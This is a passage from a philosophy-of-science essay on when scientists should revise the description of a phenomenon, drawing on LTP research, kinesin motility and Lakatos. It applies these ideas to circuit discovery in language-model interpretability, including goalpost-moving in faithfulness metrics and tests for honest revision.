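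Interneurons, which mostly inhibit their neighbors, show why the trigger needs separate study. According to *Hippocampal Somatostatin Interneurons, Long-Term Synaptic Plasticity and Memory* (2021), synapses onto one group of these cells undergo LTP even when a drug blocks the NMDA receptor. The trigger is still the familiar one, because a burst from the sending neuron has to coincide with depolarization of the receiving neuron, meaning that the inside of the cell becomes less negative. *T‐type calcium channels contribute to NMDA receptor independent synaptic plasticity* (2017) explains that in some other interneurons, LTP occurs most readily when the receiving neuron is hyperpolarized, or more negative than usual. Neither form needs the NMDA receptor, but only the second has a trigger that conflicts with the standard description, so knowing that the receptor is not involved is not enough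 to tell which form needs a new description.

The history does not fit Colaço's view perfectly, since researchers call the standard form "NMDA receptor-dependent LTP", which refers to the mechanism. *Synaptic memory and CaMKII* (2023) reviews only this form, citing its coincidence trigger and its links to memory in living animals. These reasons concern conditions and effects, but the name does not match them exactly, because the first group of interneurons has the same kind of trigger without the receptor. Malenka and Bear also mentioned "properties and mechanisms" together when they compared forms of LTP. We can conclude that researchers looked for differences in triggers and effects before they revised the description, but it is harder to show that they gave the mechanism no weight of its own.

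### When a mechanism does justify a new description

Colaço allows an exception when researchers can independently show that details of a mechanism conflict with the features or conditions in the description. Those details then warrant revising the description. For example, a mechanism might be able to start only under conditions that cannot occur together with the stated trigger.

The receptors involved in LTP suggest how this could happen. Magnesium plugs the NMDA receptor's channel until the receiving neuron is depolarized, which helps explain why the standard form of LTP needs depolarization. But certain AMPA receptors that let calcium into the cell are blocked by molecules inside it when it is depolarized. If neuroscientists showed that some form of LTP could start only through these AMPA receptors, and only while they were unblocked, it would be false to describe that form as requiring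 strong depolarization. They would also know from the mechanism which condition to write instead.

Knowing the mechanism's parts would not be enough, however. The paper on T-type channels links the same two families of receptors to LTP in several kinds of interneuron, but only some of these have the reversed trigger. Researchers would have to know what starts the mechanism as a whole, which is much harder to establish than which receptors it uses, so Colaço expects the exception to be uncommon.

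### Do hidden differences eventually show?

A mechanist can reply that two mechanisms may behave alike in every test so far but differently under new conditions, such as an unfamiliar drug, an injury or an unusual input. If this nearly always happens, waiting for behavioral evidence only delays a split that researchers will have to make anyway. Colaço answers the stronger claim that a difference in mechanism *must* make a difference to the phenomenon, pointing out that it may be irrelevant to the features and conditions in the phenomenon's description. Differences in mechanism could still nearly always lead to differences in behavior.

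Research on LTP gives the reply some support. After researchers found that different receptors were involved, they also found different triggers, including opposite ones. *Synaptic Plasticity in Cortical Inhibitory Neurons* (2020) describes early studies of interneurons with conflicting results on whether pairing weak stimulation with depolarization had any lasting effect. One possible reason is that the studies mixed cell types with different mechanisms. Sorting the cells by mechanism earlier might have prevented some of this confusion.

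But the interneurons with the familiar trigger are a counterexample, at least for the trigger. LTP is also only one case, and it is famous partly because it turned out to be so varied. To know how strong the tendency is, we would need to know how often researchers find two mechanisms but no difference in behavior, and such cases are less likely to attract attention.

The reply also becomes trivial if "new conditions" include any interference with the mechanism. Disabling a part that only one mechanism uses would then reveal a difference in behavior, and researchers would again have to split almost everything. To avoid this, mechanists have to limit the conditions to those that matter for some purpose, but a given pair of mechanisms might not behave differently under any of them. Even a mechanist who feels sure that a difference exists cannot write the new description without knowing what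 the difference is.

### A rule for circuits

For circuit research, Colaço's view implies that a difference between circuits is a reason to run behavioral tests, and that the results should decide whether the description changes. The difference alone can be weak evidence, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that researchers study 1,000 behaviors, and that in 100 of them the model responds differently to two groups of prompts. A circuit search finds different circuits in 90 of these, but also in 360 of the other 900, because searches can return different edges for the same computation. This may have happened when Bayat Makou and colleagues compared common and rare tokens. Of the 450 behaviors with different circuits, only 90, or 20 percent, need to be split.

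Now suppose the researchers test the model's outputs on new prompts for all 450 behaviors. They find a difference in 72 of the 90 behaviors that need splitting, and wrongly find a difference in 18 of the 360 that don't. In total, 90 behaviors show a difference, and 72 of them (80 percent) need splitting. Of the 360 behaviors that show no difference, 18 (5 percent) need splitting.

The circuits can help researchers choose the test. Suppose a model doing the box task uses one circuit for lists of two boxes and another for lists of six. The researchers suspect that the first circuit treats "box A" as the first box in the list, while the second matches the letter. Ordinary prompts name the boxes in alphabetical order, so both methods give the right answer. The researchers therefore try "The lamp is in box B and the coin is in box A. Box A contains the". If the model answers "lamp" but gets long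 lists right in any order, they should revise the description to say that on short lists it keeps track of objects only when the boxes are in alphabetical order. If it answers correctly on both kinds of list, they should keep one description of the behavior and report two mechanisms that produce it, at least until another test gives a different result.

Colaço's exception may be easier to satisfy in a neural network than in a brain, because researchers know exactly how the network's parts connect. For example, researchers might describe a one-layer transformer as able to repeat a word from any distance back in the text. If its attention heads can reach only the previous 512 tokens, nothing further back can affect the next prediction. Researchers can then reject the description without testing any prompts, and they know what limit to add.

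Ablation needs more care, because a model with a component ablated resembles a slice of hippocampus with an enzyme blocked. Two groups of prompts might give different results only when researchers disable a particular attention head. That difference would not change the description of what the intact model does for its users, but it would matter to a developer who planned to remove or retrain the head. Researchers can also test whether a circuit found on one group of prompts works on another. If it doesn't, they have more evidence that the mechanisms differ, but on Colaço's view they still have to look at the outputs.

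## The view that targets are chosen to suit purposes and instruments

The mechanists let evidence about a mechanism change the description of a behavior, while Colaço usually asks for evidence about the behavior itself. Other philosophers think neither kind of evidence fully settles what researchers should explain, because that also depends on what researchers want to know and can measure. Kronfeldner stresses the causes a scientific field prefers to study, Craver stresses the purposes categories serve, and Andrew Bollhagen stresses the instruments researchers use.

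### Moving down to parts and up to differences

Kronfeldner calls phenomena "moving targets" and thinks scientists can move them in two directions. Scientists move a target down when they replace the phenomenon with its parts, as geneticists did when they went from Mendelian traits to enzymes, and up when they replace it with something more abstract, such as an average difference between groups.

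Her example of moving up is human height, which genes alone can't explain. But suppose, with invented numbers, that men averaged 168 centimeters and women 156 in the fifteenth century, and that better food has since raised the averages to 178 and 166. The gap between men and women is 12 centimeters in both periods. A geneticist can explain that gap by citing genes and ignoring nutrition, while a historian can explain the 10-centimeter rise by doing the reverse. Their explanations are compatible because they address different contrasts.

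This works neatly only if better food adds the same height to everyone. If it had added 13 centimeters to men and 10 to women, the gap would have grown from 12 to 15, and nutrition would partly explain it. Kronfeldner accepts that the equal effect is an idealization, but still thinks the strategy is useful because it produces partial knowledge that scientists can later combine into an account of height.

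She compares scientists to an archer in a Jewish parable who never misses, because he shoots first and then paints the target around the arrow. The arrow stands for a cause that a field already knows how to study. She suspects that many fields grew up around such causes and the methods suited to them, rather than around particular phenomena, but she leaves it to historians to check this.

Circuit researchers move up in Kronfeldner's sense when they use the logit difference, because they go from explaining the answer "coin" to explaining its lead over "lamp". If a component raises both logits by 5, perhaps because it detects that the next word should be an object, it doesn't affect the difference and is left out of the explanation, just as nutrition is left out when explaining the gap in height. If it raises "coin" by 6 and "lamp" by 4, it adds 2 to the difference and researchers have to include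 it.

### Deciding what counts as one mechanism

The mechanists' splitting rule assumes that we can count mechanisms. Craver (2009), in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, argues that how we count them depends partly on convention. He is responding to a popular theory that a natural kind is a cluster of properties that occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. If mechanisms alone defined kinds, scientists could settle disputes about categories by finding the mechanisms. Craver replies that convention enters "partly but ineliminably" when they decide which mechanisms define a kind, whether two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one mechanism ends and another begins.

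The philosopher Jackie Sullivan explains the second of these decisions in *Long-term potentiation: One Kind or Many?* No two people have the same number of hippocampal cells connected in the same way. If every such difference mattered, each person would have their own kind of declarative memory, and neuroscientists could not generalize from one patient to the next. If they described the mechanism too abstractly, they would miss differences that do matter. They have to choose a level of detail that suits the problem. A surgeon planning to remove part of someone's hippocampus needs details that a psychologist designing a memory test can ignore.

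The different edges that Bayat Makou and colleagues found for common and rare tokens raise the same issue. Someone who wants to predict what the model will copy can treat the two circuits as one mechanism. An engineer who accepts the same facts about the edges but wants to shrink the model by deleting connections needs to know which edges the model uses for each group of tokens, and may reasonably treat the circuits as two mechanisms.

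Craver's word "partly" matters because, although scientists can choose how finely to divide memory, no choice of categories would have let H.M. remember practicing the mirror-drawing task.

### Redefining how kinesin walks

Bollhagen's example is kinesin, a protein that carries cargo around cells. It has two heads, which grip a track called a microtubule, and a stalk that connects them to the cargo. Biologists wanted to know what pattern the heads move in. This is a question about the phenomenon, separate from the question of how the molecule turns chemical energy into motion.

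In 1989 Jonathon Howard and colleagues found a way to observe a single kinesin molecule moving a microtubule. They fixed kinesin to glass with its heads up, so that it pushed the microtubule along instead of walking on it. One molecule could move a microtubule several micrometers before detaching, and they suggested that it might work "hand-over-hand", with at least one head always holding the microtubule and the two heads coordinating their movements. Over the next decade, experiments with variants of this method, the single-molecule motility assay, mostly supported both points. In 1996, for example, Ronald Vale and colleagues found that two-headed kinesin traveled an average of 600 nanometers each time it met a microtubule, while one-headed versions did not detectably move.

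But several patterns of walking met both criteria. The heads might take turns in front, or one head might always lead while the other caught up, like an inchworm. The assay could not yet distinguish these patterns, so biologists argued from other evidence. For instance, biochemists had found that each unit of the microtubule seemed to have room for only one head, which made the inchworm pattern less likely.

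Howard pointed out in 1996 that if kinesin walks hand over hand, and its two heads are identical and make identical movements, it should turn in the same direction at every step and wind up its cargo like the rubber band in a toy airplane. In 2002 Wei Hua and colleagues tested this with stiff-necked kinesin, so that any twisting force would pass to the microtubule and rotate it by half a turn per step. They didn't see any rotation.

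Hua and colleagues therefore rejected "symmetric" hand-over-hand walking, in which the molecule has the same shape at the start of every step. Their result was compatible with an "asymmetric" version, in which the molecule alternates between two shapes so that the turns cancel out. They thought it implausible that the turns would cancel exactly, and concluded that kinesin moves like an inchworm.

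Within two years, other experiments had brought biologists back to hand-over-hand walking, which they now agreed was asymmetric. In 2003 Charles Asbury and colleagues found that kinesin limps, alternating between faster and slower steps even when its two heads are identical. This suggested that the molecule alternates between two shapes. Ahmet Yildiz and colleagues then put a fluorescent dye on one head and saw it move 16 nanometers, pause while the other head presumably moved, and move again. If kinesin moved like an inchworm, each head would have moved 8 nanometers at a time.

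Before 2002, inchworm walking counted as a form of hand-over-hand walking because it met both of the original criteria. Afterward, the two were competing descriptions, although biologists kept using the old term. Bollhagen concludes that researchers reconstitute a phenomenon when they change the empirical criteria that specify it. These criteria are the features researchers use to tell one description from another, and the experiment must be able to detect them. Learning about the mechanism can lead to such a change, but Bollhagen argues that it did not here. Hua and colleagues mentioned a structural study that made asymmetric walking more plausible, but gave it no weight. They adopted torque as a criterion because it let them use their assay to distinguish patterns that it could not tell apart before.

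Torque alone did not settle the question, since neither inchworm walking nor asymmetric walking produces it. Bollhagen points out that researchers had had the equipment to detect a limp for more than ten years, and argues that they needed the new classification to look for one and see why it mattered. This is plausible for the limp, but the 16-nanometer steps would have counted against the inchworm pattern under the old criteria too.

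### What the instrument left out

Later experiments overturned part of the consensus. In *Kinesin rotates unidirectionally and generates torque while walking on microtubules*, Ramaiya, Roy and colleagues (2017) looked for torque again at different concentrations of ATP, the molecule that fuels kinesin. Earlier experiments at low concentrations had shown only occasional, random rotations. Kinesin produced no measurable torque at low concentrations, but at the high concentrations normal in cells it spun a tiny sphere attached to its stalk, and usually kept turning it in one direction. They concluded that kinesin walks hand-over-hand with a rotation at each step, much as Howard had proposed. *Motor generated torque drives coupled yawing and orbital rotations* accepts this finding. In *Neck region-microtubule interactions direct counterclockwise stepping of kinesin-1*, Chong and Iino (2026) use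 computer simulations to study on which side the rear head passes the front one.

So torque was a good criterion, because it gave later researchers something definite to measure under other conditions. Researchers first drew the wrong conclusion from it by treating a result at low ATP as a description of how kinesin walks in general. In Craver and Darden's terms, the characterization left out a condition.

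A description can also depend on the measuring device. *An Overview of Contrasting Experimental Results on Dynamics of Kinesin-1 Molecular Motors* (Xie, 2025) reviews experiments that used a laser trap to pull kinesin backward. When the trap stayed still, the pull grew as kinesin advanced, and speed fell in nearly a straight line as the pull increased. When the trap followed the molecule to keep the pull constant, speed fell slowly, then quickly, then slowly again with stronger pulls. One research group found both patterns in kinesin from the optic lobe of squid. Sullivan raises a similar concern about long-term potentiation. Laboratories trigger it with different patterns of stimulation, and one family of enzymes responds differently depending on the pattern, so neuroscientists may be using the same name for different phenomena.

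### Which behaviors circuit researchers choose

Activation patching, the main instrument in circuit research, suits some behaviors much better than others. It is easiest to use when the right answer is a single token, because researchers can then score the answer after a single run. A longer answer takes many runs, and a model can usually word it in many ways.

Patching also requires a counterfactual prompt that closely matches the original, normally down to the number of tokens, so that researchers can swap activations position by position. For the box task, they can write such a prompt by changing one letter. Writing one for "gives tactful advice" is much harder, because changing what counts as tactful usually means changing the whole situation.

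Finally, a behavior is easier to study if a small model can perform it. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, so ablating each head once on 1,000 prompts takes 144,000 runs. GPT-3 has 9,216 heads, so the same test would take about 9.2 million runs, each requiring far more computation.

A 2023 study by Michael Hanna and colleagues meets all three conditions. They gave the smallest GPT-2 sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and studied how it favors two-digit endings above 32. They selected years that GPT-2 splits into two tokens, the century and the last two digits, because otherwise the answer would not fit the test. The choice of years comes from how GPT-2 splits text, not from anything about comparing numbers, though the study's approach is still a sensible way to examine how a network compares them.

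Researchers can also narrow a less convenient behavior until it suits their methods. Suppose they want to know why a model refuses dangerous requests. Because refusals vary in wording, the researchers measure whether the model's first word is "Sorry" or "Sure". In Kronfeldner's terms, they have moved down from the refusal to one part of it. A model can begin with "Sure" and then explain why it won't help, so a circuit for the first word might explain little about whether users get dangerous information.

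If researchers choose tasks because they are tractable, their success rate on those tasks is a poor guide to how well the method works in general. Suppose people would like to explain 200 behaviors, of which 40 meet all three conditions. Researchers study only these 40 and find a faithful circuit for 32, or 80 percent. If the method would work for only 32 of the other 160, its overall success rate would be 64 out of 200, or 32 percent.

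Interpretability researchers disagree about how far convenience should guide the choice of target. Neel Nanda argues for "pragmatic" interpretability, which works on real models and judges progress by empirical feedback, even if understanding remains partial. This approach favors targets such as the dangerous request, studied with any tools that help explain it, even partly. Leo Gao defends "ambitious" interpretability, which aims to find circuits that are both necessary and sufficient for a behavior, in the hope that deeper understanding will carry over to other models. This aim makes it reasonable to begin with simple targets. In 2025 Gao and colleagues also adapted the network to the method by training transformers in which most weights are zero. They studied tasks such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close quoted text in computer code.

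### Can a target be a bad choice?

Even if purposes and instruments help to fix the target, some targets may still be better than others. Franklin-Hall (2015), in *Natural Kinds as Categorical Bottlenecks*, notes that classification is not supposed to be "anything goes", even if many schemes are equally valid for different projects. Chakravartty (2022), in *Last Chance Saloons for Natural Kind Realism*, reports a marked recent shift among philosophers toward views that make human interests central to what a kind is, and argues that such views are defensible but incompatible with traditional realism about kinds.

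The best reply is that researchers cannot decide by convention whether a target serves a purpose well. Ingo Brigandt argues in *How to philosophically tackle kinds without talking about natural kinds* that the aims behind a category determine which account of its boundaries is most appropriate. Suppose a developer wants to stop a model from inventing birthplaces for people who don't exist. A circuit for recalling stored facts is a bad target, however faithful it is, because the model has no stored facts about these people. A better target would be how the model guesses birthplaces from names.

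Researchers' purposes also determine how much of a mechanism they need to know. Kronfeldner observes that preventing malaria requires knowing only one necessary cause, such as a mosquito bite, while producing it would require knowing the full set of causes. Similarly, a developer who wants to remove a behavior from a network may need to find only one component that the behavior depends on, while a developer who wants to build the same behavior into another network needs to know much more of the mechanism.

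This reply is weaker when the purpose is to make an instrument work better. A researcher who aims for a faithfulness of 0.8 can reach it by choosing an easy target. The kinesin case suggests a stricter standard, because torque let researchers use the assay to rule out descriptions they could not test before. Suppose researchers describe a model as "adding two-digit numbers" and test it on all 8,100 pairs from 10 to 99. A model that has memorized the answers will pass, as will one that adds column by column. If the researchers extend the description to three-digit numbers, there are 810,000 pairs, far more than a small model is likely to have memorized from its training text. They can then train the model on some of these pairs and test it on the rest. Extending the description makes the test more informative and easier for the model to fail.

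Researchers can still disagree about which purposes are worth pursuing. Kronfeldner thinks there is no purely scientific way to rank the differences scientists might study, so social values will influence the choice. A company that wants a model to make up fewer birthplaces and a scientist who wants to know how networks store facts can therefore choose different targets in the same model without either being mistaken.

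## The objection that a changed target is a moved goalpost

If researchers may choose a target to suit their purposes, they can also choose it after seeing which target their circuit fits. A skeptic can object that no circuit would then ever fail. Suppose the best circuit researchers find for some behavior has a faithfulness of 0.5. They can report a failure, or they can search for another description of the behavior under which the same circuit scores 0.8 and report a circuit for that. A score of 0.8 is evidence for a circuit only because a wrong circuit would probably have scored lower, so it is not evidence if the researchers would have found a way to report 0.8 for any circuit.

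The philosophical views of revision don't remove this worry. Even if the goalpost was moved, a mechanist can say that the circuit revealed what the behavior really was, and someone who stresses purposes can say that the new target is more useful. Colaço asks for evidence about behavior, but researchers can select that evidence by testing only prompts on which the new description holds.

Interpretability researchers rarely make this objection explicitly. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small transformers, comes close. It warns that a skeptical reader cannot tell from a single claim about a circuit whether the researcher has found a mechanism or "fit a story to noise". Its remedy is to set numerical thresholds before the analysis, so that nobody can "silently" weaken a claim that misses its threshold.

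### Four ways to move the goalpost

Researchers can narrow the prompts. Suppose they want to explain how a model makes verbs agree with their subjects. Their dataset has 600 short sentences such as "The keys are" and 400 longer ones such as "The keys to the cabinet are", where another noun comes between subject and verb. The full model does equally well on both kinds, but the circuit has a faithfulness of 0.9 on the short sentences and 0.2 on the long ones, or 0.62 overall. The researchers drop the long sentences and report a circuit for agreement with a faithfulness of 0.9. But the long sentences were the interesting ones, because a model can get the short ones right using only the previous word.

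Researchers can also change the metric. Suppose a team studying how a model names capital cities plans to count how often the circuit gives the right answer by itself. The circuit succeeds on only 30 percent of prompts, because it usually continues "The capital of France is" with "the". The team then switches to the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome", on which the circuit scores 90 percent. The circuit now explains why the model prefers Paris to Rome, but not why it names a city at all.

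Sometimes the target changes but its name stays the same. Researchers looking for a circuit that detects sarcasm might find attention heads that respond to stock phrases such as "Oh, great". Their methods section describes these heads accurately, but their title calls them "a sarcasm circuit". A developer who uses the circuit to sort customer complaints will miss "I just love waiting three hours for a call back".

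Finally, researchers can present a by-product as the main finding. Suppose they fail to find a faithful circuit for multiplying three-digit numbers, but notice some attention heads that use the last digits to compute whether the product is even. They then publish a paper on how models recognize even products, and say in the introduction that this was their original question. The finding may be correct and interesting, but readers don't learn that the method failed on multiplication, so they overestimate how often it works.

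Any of these changes could be reasonable. Perhaps the model handles short sentences separately, or the logit difference measures what the team cared about from the start. The skeptic argues that the published result would look the same if neither were true.

### How much the metric and ablation can change

The objection matters more because reasonable ways of scoring the same circuit can give very different results. Miller and colleagues tested this on the GPT-2 circuit for completing a sentence with the name of the person receiving something. Its discoverers had reported that it kept 87 percent of the full model's logit difference. The score rose substantially when Miller and colleagues ablated individual connections instead of whole components. It fell when they used activations from corrupted prompts instead of averages, and when they ablated at every token position instead of only those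 the circuit specified. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100 percent or below zero. The combination that best matched the discoverers' hypothesis had a median score well above 100 percent.

Researchers can move the goalpost without cheating. Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two were the same. Researchers who try a second reasonable method after a disappointing score may feel they are correcting a mistake.

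Miller and colleagues also found that scores varied greatly between prompts, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) shows that such extremes come more from the metric than from the circuit. If the full model favors the right name by only 0.01 and the circuit favors it by 1, the circuit scores 10,000 percent. The same error on a prompt where the full model favors the right name by 4 gives a score of about 125 percent. This is a good reason to ignore the most extreme scores, but it doesn't explain why the median changes with the ablation method, since a few extreme prompts barely affect a median.

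Even researchers who agree on how to measure faithfulness can disagree about which circuits are better. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, compared two faithfulness curves for subject-verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model. Each curve shows how faithfulness changes as researchers add components to the circuit in order of estimated importance. One curve is already above zero for the smallest circuits. The other stays at zero until the circuit contains about 1 percent of the components, then rises past the full model's score. Three ways of summarizing the curves give different winners (higher is better in each row):

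| Summary of the curve | Early riser | Late riser |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| Closeness to the full model's score | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Average that gives small circuits more weight | 0.76 | 0.59 |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues devised the last summary. They argue that the other two give a circuit with 1 percent of the components no more weight than one with 50 percent, even though researchers look for circuits to trace a behavior to a few parts. The argument is sensible, but if a researcher made it only after seeing the curves, it would be hard to tell whether they just wanted the curve that rises early to score best.

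They also measured how much disrupting a task's circuit reduces performance on that task, and how much it reduces performance on other tasks. On the same model, one established search method matched the best methods on the first measure for four of five tasks. But for three tasks, disrupting the circuit it found reduced performance more on the other tasks, on average, than on the task the circuit was supposed to explain. Someone who reported only the first measure could present general-purpose components as a circuit for agreement.

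The choice of ablation can also affect whether faithfulness identifies the better of two circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of the same size, found by the same method, and checks which behaves better on prompts not used in the search. In one group of circuits, the worse circuit scored higher on faithfulness in 24.4 percent of comparisons when the researchers ablated with activations from other prompts, and in 46.2 percent, close to chance, when they ablated with average activations.

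These results support the skeptic's claim that researchers have room to make a circuit look successful, but circuits can still fail when researchers hold the target and the criteria fixed. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) set out three properties of an ideal circuit: it performs as well as the full model, removing it eliminates the ability, and it has no redundant connections. Circuits built into synthetic models did well on tests of these properties, but circuits discovered in trained models didn't fully meet the standard. One of the best known passed two of the three tests.

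### Hypothesizing after the results are known

Psychologists have argued about a similar practice for decades. In *HARKing* (1998), Norbert Kerr named it "hypothesizing after the results are known" and defined it as presenting a hypothesis based on one's results as though one had held it beforehand. Two of the twelve harms he listed apply to circuits: other researchers don't find out what failed, as in the multiplication example, and the field accumulates narrow theories tied to particular conditions, as in the agreement example. Kerr suspected that the harms outweighed the benefits, but called this an open question.

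The usual statistical complaint is about the number of attempts. If a researcher tests 20 false hypotheses, each with an independent 5 percent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. A reader who sees only the one that passed will think the chance of a false success was 5 percent. Trying 20 combinations of prompts, metric and ablation creates the same problem, though a smaller one if the combinations tend to succeed or fail together.

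In a paper also titled *HARKing*, Mohseni argues that the practice can make published findings less or more reliable, depending on how plausible the chosen hypotheses were before anyone saw the data. Suppose true hypotheses pass a test 80 percent of the time and false ones 5 percent of the time. If researchers test 1,000 hypotheses and 500 are true, 400 true ones and 25 false ones pass, so about 6 percent of those that pass are false. If only 100 are true, 80 true ones and 45 false ones pass, so 36 percent of those that pass are false. HARKing does harm when it leads researchers to pick from the less plausible group while readers assume they picked from the more plausible one.

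Whether narrowing the target moves the goalpost depends on what the researchers claim. "The circuit handles agreement in short sentences" is more plausible than "the circuit handles agreement" because it is a weaker claim. "The model treats short sentences as a separate task" is a further claim, and the researchers' only reason to believe it may be that their circuit did badly on long sentences.

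Rubin (2022), in *The Costs of HARKing*, defends the practice further. He imagines a researcher who finds that eating apples improves students' mood, and only then learns from the literature that vitamin C improves mood and that apples are rich in it. Readers can judge this reasoning without considering the new result, so the result can still count as support, even if the researcher's paper misleads them about whether the hypothesis or the result came first. It would be illegitimate to use the same result both to make the hypothesis plausible and to confirm it.

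This defense covers some revisions of a target. If linguists already had good reason to separate short sentences from long ones, the circuit researchers could cite that reason. But Rubin is much stricter about omitting a failed hypothesis, which he accepts only if it was poorly tested and has nothing to do with the paper's conclusions. In the agreement example, the researchers tested the original target properly, and it is closely related to their conclusions, so even on Rubin's fairly permissive account they should have reported it.

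### Changing the subject

Statistics can't settle whether an explanation of the new target answers the old question. Philosophers have debated this issue about Rudolf Carnap's method of "explication", which replaces a vague concept with a more precise one. Pinder (2018) explains in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy* that Carnap required the new concept to be precise, simple, fruitful, and similar enough to the old one to take over most of its uses. In science, a fruitful concept is one that helps people state general laws. Carnap's example was replacing "warmer", which depends on how things feel, with temperature, which appears in the laws of gases. Circuit researchers do something similar when they replace "knows the capital of France" with a difference between two logits.

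P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that using scientific concepts in this way does not solve a typical philosophical problem and serves only "to change the subject". Pinder illustrates the point with a plate that feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Neither seems mistaken, yet nothing can be both warm and cold, so the plate apparently can't be either. Measuring the plate's temperature doesn't reveal where this reasoning went wrong. The puzzle doesn't arise for temperature, because temperature doesn't have to match how anything feels.

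Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, handy for many purposes but crude. Nobody accuses a bacteriologist who uses a microtome, a machine for cutting very thin slices, of avoiding the problem of how to use a pocketknife. This reply is flawed, as the philosopher Patrick Maher has pointed out, because the bacteriologist was never trying to solve a problem about the pocketknife.

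Whether a new target changes the subject therefore depends on the original question. A researcher who wants to know how attention heads pass information to each other can use any convenient, precise task, because the task is only a tool. The developer with the customer complaints asked about sarcasm in the ordinary sense, and a circuit for stock phrases doesn't answer that question, however precisely someone defines "stock phrase".

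Pinder notes that Strawson's charge applies only to people who discard the old concept. Those who keep it alongside the new one can study how the two are related. Maher argues that if the concepts have agreed in other cases, a result about the new, precise concept is some evidence about the old, vague one. Suppose researchers collect 1,000 sentences, half of them sarcastic, and compare the circuit's output with human readers' judgments. If the two match on 950 sentences, findings about the circuit probably reveal something about how the model detects sarcasm, but if they match on only 550, barely better than chance, the findings reveal very little. Researchers can make this comparison only if they still have a separate way to identify sarcasm.

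### Progressive and degenerating revisions

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science and mathematics, asked when scientists may revise a theory to rescue it from contrary evidence. He thought they often should, because every theory faces contrary evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, he believed astronomers had been right to keep Newton's mechanics for decades after noticing that it didn't fit Mercury's orbit.

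Lakatos (1970), in *Science as Successful Prediction*, judges a series of revisions rather than a single theory. He calls a series theoretically progressive if each new version predicts some fact that nobody had reason to expect, and empirically progressive if some of these predictions come true. A series that fails either condition is degenerating. For example, Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict when a comet would return, and the comet returned as predicted decades later. Lakatos's example of degeneration was Marxism, whose supporters had expected revolution to come first in the most industrialized country and explained why it came in backward Russia only after it happened. He also had a low opinion of revisions that remove a contradiction by reinterpreting words and leave the theory with less content.

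Lakatos called these changes "problemshifts", but admitted in a footnote that he meant changes of theory rather than of problem. His standard can still be extended to targets, because a characterization also predicts when a behavior will occur. Dropping the long sentences from the agreement study produces no new predictions. But suppose the researchers look at the circuit and propose that, in short sentences, the model treats a noun as plural if it ends in "s". They should then expect it to write "The lens are" and "The children is", which nobody would have expected from the original description. If the model makes these mistakes, the researchers have learned something new about its behavior, and otherwise their revision has failed.

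Lakatos's work on mathematics shows that narrowing a claim can also be progressive. One conjecture was that in any solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus edges plus faces is 2. For a cube, this is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cubic hollow inside it gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. A mathematician could save the conjecture by excluding hollow solids, which is equivalent to dropping prompts that don't fit.

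The proof suggests a better restriction. The proof works by removing one face and stretching the rest of the surface flat, which is impossible for the hollow cube. If mathematicians limit the conjecture to solids that can be flattened this way, they also exclude a picture frame with mitered corners, which has no hollow inside. They are right to exclude it, because the frame gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0 rather than 2. Understanding why the formula holds led them to a second exception, and the mechanists hope that understanding a mechanism will likewise help researchers improve a description.

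### Four tests for a revision

The best reply to the skeptic is that researchers may revise a target if the revision could turn out to be wrong and readers can see what happened to the original question. This leads to four tests, which are drawn from the arguments above, though none of the sources proposes them as a set.

1. Do the researchers say openly that they changed the target?
2. Does evidence beyond what they used to find the circuit support the new description?
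3. Does the new description correctly predict the model's behavior on new inputs?
4. Do the researchers record which part of the old question they have not answered?

Openness lets readers take the number of attempts into account. Mohseni distinguishes HARKing from a transparent version in which researchers say that they chose the hypothesis after seeing the data. *Position* (2026) calls for similar disclosure in interpretability, asking that any paper making a causal claim list its assumptions and explain how the conclusions would change if they were false. But openness alone is not enough, because researchers can announce an arbitrary change as openly as a good one.

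Rubin's point about using a result twice explains why further evidence is needed. If someone paints a target around an arrow, we can ask the archer to hit the same target again. The team studying capital cities could likewise score their circuit with a different ablation method, or replace "Rome" with other wrong answers. They could also ablate parts of the network outside the circuit. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) treats it as a warning sign if this changes the behavior about as much as ablating the circuit does.

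New inputs have to differ from the old ones in a way that could show the description is wrong. Lakatos did not count predicting another white swan as progress. Similarly, 500 more short sentences with different nouns would hardly test a description of agreement in short sentences, but "The lens" and "The children", a singular that ends in "s" and a plural that doesn't, would test the idea about the letter "s". If possible, someone who doesn't want the description to succeed should choose the inputs.

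Recording which part of the question remains unanswered addresses Strawson's complaint, and it also lets researchers legitimately report by-products. In Lakatos's dialogue about the conjecture on solids, a teacher remarks that Columbus "did not reach India but he discovered something quite interesting". The researchers who found the heads for even products could say the same of their work, provided they admit that they did not explain multiplication.

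Some researchers go further and commit in advance to how they will judge their results. For *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules a model retains during training, the researchers registered their metrics, thresholds and predictions before they had the relevant data. They also listed results that would count strongly against their claims. Seven of these applied, and the researchers reported that two had occurred. They trained more copies of the model and left them unexamined for a later replication. Researchers who commit in advance can still change their minds. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* credits three of its most useful results to fixed thresholds that made its failures impossible to explain away.

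However, the four tests don't require registration. Rubin (2025) argues that whether registration helps readers judge a test's severity depends on which philosophy of science they accept. Researchers who didn't foresee the right description can still test it properly afterward. They need fresh inputs each time they revise it, and they should report how many revisions they tried.

A revision can pass some of these tests and fail others. If the idea about the letter "s" correctly predicts the model's mistakes, it is probably true even if the researchers hide that they set out to explain agreement in general. Hiding this would mislead readers about how much of agreement anyone can explain, but not about the letter "s". If the researchers admit the change and list the long sentences as unexplained, but never try the model on "The lens", they have reported the change honestly but their description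 is still a guess.

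## Induction heads and two meanings of in-context learning

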